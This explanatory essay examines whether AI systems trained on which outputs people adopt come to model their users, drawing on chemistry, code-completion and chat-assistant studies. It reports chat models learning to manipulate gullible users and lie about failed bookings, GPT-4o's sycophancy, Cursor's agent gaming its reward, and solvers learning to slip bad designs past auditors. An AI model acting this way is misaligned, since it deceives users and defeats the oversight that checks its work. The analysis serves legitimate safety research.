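Medicinal chemists spend much of their time deciding which candidate molecules are worth making. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a model how chemists make these decisions. Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis looked at pairs of molecules and picked the one they would rather follow up early in a project. The researchers kept the question vague to get quick judgements, and collected more than 5,000 of them. These choices were explicit feedback, whereas a working solver would mostly record which outputs people went on to use.

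The model, MolSkill, works like a chess rating system. A neural network scores each molecule from its structure, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a chemist prefers one to the other. After every thousand answers, the program selected pairs whose outcome it could not predict confidently for the next questions, much as the simulated film service of Bhagat and colleagues chose its questions.

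Before collecting most of the data, the researchers checked whether the chemists shared a taste that a model could learn. In two trial rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists each judged the same 200 pairs of molecules, plus 20 repeats. Agreement between chemists, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Kappa averaged about 0.6 between a chemist's first and second answers to the same pair. If both answers were equally common, these values mean that two chemists picked the same molecule about 68 per cent of the time, and a chemist repeated their own choice about 80 per cent of the time. The difference suggests that chemists also have personal tastes, although they may have remembered some of the repeated pairs.

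The model's AUC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when all the data had been used. On the pairs from the trial rounds, the AUC was about 0.75, equivalent to predicting roughly 68 per cent of choices correctly if the scores follow bell curves. The model therefore predicted a chemist's choice about as well as a colleague's choice would have. In principle, it could do better. If four in five chemists prefer the same molecule in every pair, two chemists picked at random agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 80 per cent of the time.

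The learned score had a correlation below 0.4 with every standard chemical measure the researchers tried. The highest was with QED, a widely used formula for how much a molecule resembles a drug. Random noise could also produce such weak correlations, but the score predicts choices, so it contains some information that the standard measures lack. For example, long carbon chains and sugar-like pieces lower the score, and several nitrogen-containing rings that are common in drugs raise it.

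People still disagree about how useful the extra information is. Practical Cheminformatics' *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (2023), a blog post, reports a test of MolSkill on marketed drugs and on 2,000 bizarre molecules that no chemist would expect to exist. MolSkill separated the two groups, but the blogger would probably still choose QED because its workings are easier to understand. MolSkill's developers replied that chemists should first remove problem molecules with standard filters. They said that MolSkill could then still tell the bizarre molecules from a sample of ordinary ones, while QED could not.

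Other researchers have used MolSkill as a human model, since it predicts what chemists want. *E-GuARD*, a project on detecting molecules that give misleading laboratory results, used MolSkill's scores instead of expert chemists' judgments to pick generated molecules for a training set. In a project described in *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024), general-purpose language models did little better than guessing when predicting chemical preferences, with 49 to 61 per cent accuracy compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

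Choung and colleagues also used the score to steer a program that designs molecules. When the program pushed scores near or beyond the limits of the range in the data, it began to produce odd and invalid molecules. The model rated these structures highly, but its training data included no chemists' judgements from those parts of chemistry.

These results concern the chemists' shared taste. In the main rounds, the researchers pooled the 35 chemists' answers, so the model could not learn individual preferences. The researchers also did not test whether choices revealed a chemist's seniority, location or scientific background, though the chemists differed in all three.

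### How much of a researcher's taste is personal

Separating one person's taste from everyone else's requires several people to judge the same things. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers rate the same 2,000 research ideas, which AI had generated in response to 400 real requests, most of them scientific or technical. The team trained a separate model to predict each researcher's ratings, using 320 of the requests, and tested both models on each researcher's ratings for the other 80. The table shows how often a model correctly predicted which of two ideas the researcher had rated higher.

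| Whose ratings | Model trained on the same person | Model trained on the other person |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| Second researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a model of the other researcher's taste achieved 93 per cent of the possible gain over guessing for the first researcher and 82 per cent for the second. Models trained on the ratings of three commercial language models predicted the two researchers' preferences correctly only 46 to 67 per cent of the time, so the researchers shared something that those language models did not.

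Two people are too few to show how much researchers differ in general. Gu and colleagues then trained an idea generator for each person, and the two researchers preferred its ideas to those of an older commercial model, GPT-4.1, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be luck. The results also don't show that personalizing the training helped, because neither researcher compared their own generator with one trained for someone else.

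### Coding assistants trained on acceptance

Programmers create a record of which suggestions they accept whenever they use code completion. The editor shows a suggestion in grey, and the programmer gives implicit feedback either by pressing Tab to insert it or by continuing to type.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses this record to train the model that writes the suggestions. Its engineers described the method in 2025. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, which comes to more than 400 million requests a day. On each request it either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion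 is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, but it needs data from the current version of the model, because an older version's suggestions would have drawn different responses. So Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next update, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours.

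The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

To decide when to withhold a suggestion, the model needs some way to predict whether the programmer will accept it. Cursor's engineers presume that the model has learned an internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, but they "leave that up to the optimizer" and do not report checking whether it has. An earlier tool, GitHub Copilot, kept its prediction separate from the model that wrote the code. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot computed a score from 11 inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed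 nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Engineers can read the weights on those 11 inputs, but if Cursor's model contains a similar estimate, it is somewhere in the network that also writes the code.

A high acceptance rate does not mean the code is good. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites a finding by Mozannar and colleagues that optimising for acceptance led to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. Cursor's full reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion, which may counter this effect.

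By 2026 Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning billions of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) from users' sessions into rewards, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The engineers are also exploring versions for particular organisations, because training on one group's sessions would fit the model to that group's habits. Cursor was reporting on its own product, and it didn't include results for individual users.

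### What predicts whether a developer accepts a suggestion

JetBrains, another maker of code editors, has published more about its users' choices. de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that users accepted about 31 per cent of the suggestions they saw, close to the 27 per cent for Copilot in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022). The researchers used logs of accepted and rejected suggestions to train a filter that hides suggestions a user is likely to reject. Its inputs describe the user's behaviour in the editor, the surrounding code and the suggestion itself.

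In tests with 157 to 278 users per programming language, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33 to 48 per cent. The share of users' code that came from completions seemed to fall by 10 to 14 per cent, though these drops were not statistically significant. The researchers looked at the cases their models had got wrong and found that acceptance was "often a matter of personal preference". They see adapting to individual users as the easiest improvement left to make.

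Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, measured how much a developer's own history helps predict whether they will accept a suggestion. They analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. They gave their program 12 facts about each suggestion, such as the editor version and the share of recent suggestions accepted by the developer and within the project, but not the code itself. They trained it on the first 80 per cent of the suggestions and tested it on the rest.

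| Information the program had | Accuracy, all suggestions | Accuracy, equal numbers accepted and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 facts | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| Without the project's history | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Without the developer's history | 90.3% | 85.3% |
| Without the editor version | 89.9% | 82.6% |

The published error rates imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten, so always predicting rejection would be about 90 per cent accurate on all suggestions and 50 per cent accurate on the balanced set. Removing the developer's past acceptance rate from the inputs lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on all suggestions and 3.9 on the balanced set.

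Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ meaningfully in their own features, such as length and similarity to the code before them. Developers may still consider what a suggestion contains. Jiang and colleagues point out that the most important factor is probably whether the suggestion matches what the developer was about to write, which nobody can measure in advance.

The accuracy may also be lower for new users, because Jiang and colleagues split the data by date and most of the developers probably appear in both parts. The editor version may also partly identify a team or a period. A developer's acceptance rate could reflect the work rather than the person, since someone who writes a lot of routine code will get more usable suggestions. Even so, information about who the user is can help a system that is rewarded for acceptance. In this study, the useful information was a running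 count of how often someone accepted suggestions, which is a very limited model of a person.

### Chat assistants trained on approval

Coding tools learn about people only through their work, whereas people tell chat assistants about their worries and plans. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chat model is trained on its users' approval. The experiment used a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with other language models playing the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the chat model and marked some of its replies as good or bad. Training then made the approved kind of reply more likely.

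In one set of conversations, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. When every user approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2 per cent of users approve of such replies, and gave those users background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these few users to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible, so it could use other cues to tell the groups apart.

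Common tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change when 2 per cent of users were receptive. Removing the worst conversations from the training data helped in some settings but not in others. In one setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users disliked hearing about errors. After the researchers filtered out these lies, it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

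The experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour in a simulation, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues also explain why paid raters would be harder to target. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. It can treat people differently only if the conversation contains a clue about what kind of person each one is.

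A related problem appeared in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the assistant flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the model's main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

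OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after the release was complete. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not measure how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI's explanation doesn't require the model to have learned which users liked flattery, because if agreeable answers get more thumbs-up on average, training will make the model more agreeable to everyone.

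Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to exploit a reward based on users' reactions. Cursor had been excluding sessions with invalid commands from training, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

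Both tricks exploited how Cursor calculated the reward, and neither required the agent to know anything about a particular user's character. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, because they are trying to get something done. Their argument is more convincing for code, which people soon run, than for personal advice, because the people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it.

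### Finding people inside a technical model

None of these studies probed a technical model for traits of the people whose choices trained it. Ganhör and colleagues did this for gender in film and music recommenders. A similar test on a coding assistant would require its internal representations and facts about its users, and Cursor and JetBrains have published neither.

The closest result comes from chemistry, though it concerns people who make molecules rather than people who choose them. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects. They linked each molecule to the researchers who reported it, then trained a classifier to pick an author from 1,815 candidates using only the molecule's structure. Its first guess was right 27 per cent of the time, and a correct name was among its first five guesses 60 per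 cent of the time, against 0.15 per cent for a baseline that used only how common each author was.

The test molecules had different core structures from those in the training data, so the classifier was not just recognising close copies. It may still have relied as much on each laboratory's research topic as on its style, since a group that studies one disease makes related molecules for years. As with chess and code, making a molecule also involves far more decisions than picking one from a list.

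Blevins and Quigley then tested whether guesses about authorship were enough to predict a molecule's activity. They gave a second program only the classifier's 1,815 author probabilities and the name of a protein, and had it predict whether the molecule was active against that protein. Its AUC was 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a program that received the molecule's structure. They conclude that models can do well on this kind of test by learning which laboratories work on which proteins, without learning much chemistry.

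That conclusion needs some care, because the author probabilities contain a lot of information about chemistry. Simple classifiers could recover individual features of a molecule's structure from them with a typical AUC of about 0.9. Giving the program both the structure and the author probabilities raised its AUC only to 0.658, as one would expect if the two contain much the same information. This leaves open whether a model trained on structures represents the people who made the molecules.

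## What the record implies for a solver that sees which outputs people adopt

Whether it matters that a technical model represents people depends on the reasons for keeping people out of it. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, gave those reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wanted more research on AI systems that work well without human models, a term they used for anything from a learned predictor of people's approval to an imitation of human thinking.

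### Why keep people out of the model

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Before building anything, engineers run it on made-up cities and look over the designs. If the system models only transport, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good. If it also models what engineers approve of, the design may suit their judgement better than it suits the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of *independent audits* and compare it to studying past tests instead of the subject.

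Suppose one design in ten is good, and the engineers pass 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then half of the designs they pass are good. If the system can predict the engineers well enough to get 60 per cent of its bad designs past them, only one in seven of the designs they pass is good, even though the engineers are as careful as before.

Modeling humans could also make programming errors worse. If a bug makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that goal were about puzzles than about people's preferences. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019, while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The staff were asleep and found out when training had finished.

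Their third concern is manipulation. A system that hides its activity or breaks out of a secure computer has to predict what people will overlook, and a good model of people helps with that. Kumar and Garrabrant call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". One reader objected that a police department could train a program to predict which crimes detectives will solve without anyone fearing it was close to committing the perfect crime. That objection is fair for a program that only makes predictions, but the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues became manipulative within a few rounds because its training rewarded manipulation.

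Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system can't avoid all information about people. Even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about its designer, especially if the designer meant it to resemble a problem that people care about. Audits add more information, because engineers who reject a design, debug the system and try again favour versions whose designs get past them, whether or not the designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant call this *outer-loop optimisation*. They worry more about *in-loop optimisation*, where the system itself optimises against a model of people, because it exerts stronger pressure and does so more often.

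Users' choices can carry far more information than a team's. A team that chooses between two versions of a solver every week makes 52 choices a year, which carry at most 52 bits. If a thousand users each pick one of four candidates three times every working day, their choices carry up to 1.5 million bits a year. As long as those choices only inform the team's weekly decision, the selection stays in the outer loop. If they update the solver directly, as users' reactions update Cursor's models every few hours, the selection becomes part of training. Users' rejections of bad outputs then no longer serve only as an audit, because they also reward the solver for learning what users will accept.

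### What human oversight adds

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, was less convinced. In a February 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, he argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback. A system that people train to design transistors would mostly learn about transistors.

They agreed in the conversation that the subject of the feedback also matters. Feedback on how a system reasons contains more information about people than feedback on its results, which can contain little. This is because there may be no neutral standard of good reasoning, so the system learns what its overseers consider sound. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up, but would hardly change the amount in a sales system, which needs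 so much anyway.

Shah still thought oversight could be worth this drawback. People who follow a system's reasoning may catch a bad plan before it does harm, which they could not do if the system were barred from learning about them. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. He now thought overseers might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but had little hope that they could tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. A ban on all thoughts about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative ones. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also warned that a far more capable system might quickly start to learn about people for its own purposes.

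Both men thought an approach without human models was unlikely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted more work on it because none of the alternatives satisfied him either.

Adoption records give feedback on results, but people's decisions determine which results count as good, so a solver trained on these records can learn about people. Shah was willing to accept that drawback in exchange for inspection of the solver's reasoning, which training on adoption records doesn't provide.

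### How a solver differs from a recommender

Six conditions helped researchers and companies infer things about people from their choices. A solver meets some of these conditions fully and others only if its operator arranges for them.

| Condition | Video or shopping service | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Many choices per person | 332 videos a day for the average TikTok donor | About five code suggestions per working day in the data of Jiang and colleagues; fewer where testing an output takes days |
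| A persistent identity | An account, often for years | An account, if the operator links choices to it |
| Options that carry human meaning | Films, songs, products and political posts | Proofs, code and molecules, which differ mainly in quality and style |
| Tastes that many users share | Strong enough to predict what a newcomer will like | Present among chemists and researchers |
| Labels, or prior knowledge that can name a trait | Profiles, surveys or a language model | Usually no labels, but a language model has prior knowledge |
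| Training that rewards predicting the person | Yes, as the main purpose | Only if the operator trains on adoption |

Predictions from Facebook Likes, bank statements and chess games all improved most with the first few items, so the number of choices matters less than it seems. Shared taste lets a system predict the choices of someone it has little data on, but it also means each choice reveals less about what distinguishes that person from everyone else.

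The largest difference between a solver and a recommender is in what users' choices reveal. Preferring one film to another may reflect age, politics or religion, while the choice of a sorting routine probably reflects little besides programming habits. But users also have to tell a solver what they want, and their requests may include their own code or the disease they are studying. These requests probably reveal more than their choices do, just as people's YouTube searches revealed more than their viewing. An operator who removes account names from a coding assistant's records still has samples of each programmer's style.

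### How much a year of choices could reveal

Suppose someone asks a solver for help three times a day, gets four candidates each time and keeps one. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so over 250 working days the ceiling is

3 × 250 × 2 = 1,500 bits

Suppose also that in 90 per cent of these choices one candidate is so plainly the best that anybody would pick it. Those choices reveal nothing about the person. The other 75 carry at most 150 bits, still more than four times the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world.

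The 150 bits is an upper limit, reached only if all four candidates are equally popular, each person would always make the same choice again, and no choice can be predicted from the others. Real choices are partly random and partly shared with other people. A random pick among four good candidates would also carry 2 bits, but it would reveal nothing about the person.

The Novartis chemists' choices give a rough idea of how much a choice reveals about the person making it. Chemists repeated their own choice between two molecules about 80 per cent of the time and agreed with a colleague about 68 per cent of the time. In a simple model that fits both figures, each chemist has a favourite in every pair and picks it 89 per cent of the time, while the more popular molecule gets 80 per cent of all picks. An observer who knows only which molecule is more popular has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about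 a pick. Also knowing the chemist's favourite reduces this to 0.51 bits. The pick therefore carries 0.21 bits of information about the chemist, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two options.

If the same share applies to choices among four candidates, the estimates become:

| Assumption about the 750 choices | Bits about the person |
|---|---|
| All are entirely personal | 1,500 |
| Quality settles 90%, and the rest are entirely personal | 150 |
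| Quality settles 90%, and the rest are as personal as the chemists' choices | 32 |
| Quality settles 50%, and the rest are as personal as the chemists' choices | 160 |

So under fairly ordinary assumptions, the margin above 33 bits disappears. Even 32 bits is probably too high, because one taste can explain many choices. If a chemist dislikes long carbon chains, the tenth rejection of such a molecule reveals little that the first nine didn't. But identifying a solver's user doesn't require searching the whole world, and finding one person among a company's thousand chemists takes only about 10 bits.

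The operator usually knows who is logged in, so the 33 bits mainly measure how distinctive a record is. A distinctive record can still reveal very little about what someone values, as the chess results showed.

### How much of the record a model would learn

A model also learns only part of what its training data contains. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and gets a reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that each attempt supplies about one bit, because the reward indicates little more than whether the attempt went well. A model that learns by imitating text gets information from every token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, which by this estimate supplied about 5.3 million bits. About 3,500 people using the solver in the example would supply as many bits in a year if each supplied the maximum of 1,500.

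In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much a model retained. They kept a language model fixed except for an *adapter*, a small set of added, adjustable numbers. They trained some adapters to imitate the answers to 2,000 addition problems and others by rewarding the model's own correct answers. Both methods brought accuracy on new problems to about 95 per cent.

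The researchers then checked how much better each adapter predicted the answers it had trained on than the answers to similar unseen problems. To allow for one set being easier, they subtracted the gap they found for adapters trained on entirely different problems. The imitating adapters had stored about 193 bits specific to their 2,000 examples, and the rewarded ones about 57. The rewarded adapters had made 48,000 attempts each, so they kept about 0.1 per cent of the 48,000 bits available at one bit per attempt. They had room for far more, since similar adapters trained to memorise random text held at least 2 bits per adjustable number, which would be more than 4 million bits for an adapter of this size.

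In another test, the researchers planted secret two-digit codes in the training data. The adapters trained by imitation stored 92 per cent of the information in the codes, while those trained by reward stored none, because they rarely guessed a code correctly and so were rarely rewarded. A solver that learns from adoption would have the same difficulty learning an unusual preference if it never produced anything that satisfied it.

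This protection is weaker for preferences that the solver's ordinary outputs already satisfy. Tan and colleagues point out that a rewarded attempt contains the whole answer, so a model can store answers it often produces even though the reward is only one bit. People can adopt only what a solver has produced, so their favourites will often be among these answers. The experiment used a small model and problems with one correct answer for everyone, so it measured the model's memory for examples and didn't test what it remembers about people.

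### What a language model already knows about people

A solver that starts with no knowledge of people would have to learn from the record what kinds of users exist and which kind each user is. If the solver is built on a language model, it has already been trained on a great deal of text about people, so it only needs the record to work out which description fits each user. Identifying one of 16 familiar types of user takes 4 bits, if users' choices are informative enough to tell the types apart.

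In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Amazon purchases of 3,449 Americans, averaging 272 items each, and asked them to guess each buyer's gender. Without labelled examples, the models had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.70, compared with about 0.5 for a coin toss. Chen and colleagues also needed no labelled examples to infer traits from Facebook ads. In the shopping study, asking the models not to rely on stereotypes lowered their scores by only 0.008 on average, so telling a solver to ignore who its users are may have little effect.

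Prior knowledge can also let a solver infer people's traits from little data. When Zaman and Garimella had a language model infer people's traits from their ChatGPT messages, most of the evidence about gender and country was in the first 5 per cent of a person's history. But the model treated technical skill as a sign of being Western. It misidentified the country of about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users, often classifying them as American or British. A solver with the same assumptions might be confidently wrong about many of the people who use it for technical work.

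These models worked from product names and messages, which carry more human meaning than a choice between two proofs. Still, Kumar and Garrabrant had expected training on human text to produce models of humans, and suggested that training in a computer-generated world would be less likely to do so. A solver built on a language model would therefore know something about people even if the adoption record were withheld. The record adds evidence about its particular users, and training on the record rewards the solver for using that evidence.

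### The case that the lesson carries over

The embeddings of film and music recommenders came to encode gender because tastes that differ between men and women helped predict choices. Training a solver on adoption likewise rewards it for encoding whatever helps predict adoption, and facts about the user, such as a developer's past acceptance rate, seem to help.

As solvers improve, the record of people's choices would also contain less information about mathematics or chemistry and more about the users, because correctness would settle fewer of the choices. When only one of four candidates works, nearly everyone picks it, but when all four work, people choose the one they find clearest, most familiar or most convincing. If quality settled half of the choices in the estimate, instead of 90 per cent, the ceiling on personal information would rise from 150 to 750 bits.

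A solver can also learn to please its users without information about each one, as ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 suggests. People often adopt a long proof or a complicated program without checking every step. Training on their decisions therefore rewards work that persuades them, even when it is wrong.

### The case that it does not

A solver trained on adoption gains most from being correct, because people run the code, test the molecule or check the proof, and abandon whatever fails. If correctness explains most of their choices, training will mostly improve the solver's technical knowledge, and modeling the users would add only a little to its reward. In film recommendation, no fact about a film makes it the right choice for everyone, so a system can't do much better than recommending popular films unless it learns about its users.

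Any personal taste that remains may also be harmless. Knowing that a chemist dislikes long carbon chains doesn't help a system blackmail her or find out how she votes. Researchers have not tested whether people's choices between technical outputs reveal sensitive traits such as political views, so there is no evidence that they do. People's choices may also become more alike when they can recognise the best option, as with strong chess players.

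This is a good answer to the fear that a solver would learn enough about people to manipulate them in general, but a weaker answer to the concern about audits. To get a bad molecule past a chemist, a solver needs only information about what convinces that chemist, or chemists in general. An adoption record contains that information, and a narrow model is enough to use it. The record of recommenders therefore gives more reason to expect a solver to learn what its reviewers accept than to learn about them more broadly.

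The risk also depends on the field. A coding assistant that is built on a language model, has millions of users, and is trained on which suggestions they accept meets nearly all the conditions in the comparison above. A theorem prover that learns only from a proof checker meets few of them, even if mathematicians later choose among its proofs.

### Design choices and their costs

An operator can use a proof checker or a set of tests to check outputs before people see them. The results can also serve as the reward, which removes the reason to train on people's choices. But if the operator still trains on those choices, checking could make them reveal more about people's tastes. The checker has already removed the candidates that people would have rejected as wrong, so a larger share of the remaining choices depends on taste.

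The drawback is that someone has to specify in advance what counts as a good output. Kumar and Garrabrant note that such specifications are fragile because they usually leave out things people care about. Code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one the mathematician meant. For many molecules, the only real check is a laboratory experiment.

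If the solver shows one output instead of four, the user can only accept or reject it. That choice reveals at most 1 bit rather than 2, so the yearly ceiling in the estimate falls from 1,500 bits to 750. At the 31 per cent acceptance rate that JetBrains reported, it would be about 670 bits. Users also can't compare alternatives, which may be how they notice that one is flawed. But they may respond to a bad output by explaining what they wanted, and an explanation can reveal far more than a choice among four candidates.

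Pooling the adoption record removes the persistent identity, because the operator deletes account names and session numbers and mixes everyone's choices together before training. The solver can then learn what chemists tend to like, but has more difficulty learning what one chemist likes. In the small study by Gu and colleagues, each researcher's ratings predicted the other's nearly as well as their own, so giving up personalisation might reduce accuracy only slightly.

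Pooling does not hide tastes that most users share, including a weakness for confident explanations. It may also fail to hide individuals if the operator keeps the requests. Adversarial training could remove some of the remaining information about users, but in recommenders it left traces of gender and in one case made gender easier to detect.

An operator who discards the record avoids these problems but loses evidence about how the solver behaves. Without usage data, Cursor's engineers might have taken much longer to notice that their agent was avoiding risky edits.

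Discarding records also can't guarantee that a solver knows nothing about its users' tastes. Paul Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) argues that some information about people will inevitably leak, since anything people have made contains clues to how they think. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compares hiding information to "security through obscurity", because its safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working them out. He preferred methods that would remain safe even if the system understood people well. His argument counts against relying on secrecy alone, but inferring users' tastes from scattered clues is still harder than getting a daily log of them.

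The most direct option is to keep the record but not train on it. Engineers can read it to find faults and decide which version to release, so people's choices influence the solver only through the engineers' decisions. This removes the reward for predicting users, though not the knowledge of people that a language model already has. It works only if the engineers also release new versions on grounds other than adoption. A team that automatically kept whichever of a thousand versions had the highest adoption rate would restore much of the pressure to predict users.

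Giving up this training would be expensive. Williams and colleagues explain that user feedback is free to a company, serves its commercial interests and lets it adapt a model to each person. Cursor's training on acceptance reduced unwanted suggestions, and a competitor that refused to train this way would have to pay for automatic checks or expert reviewers to get a similar improvement. With expert reviewers, the solver could still learn what they approve of, but it would have fewer judgements to learn from and usually couldn't tell which expert would read its work.
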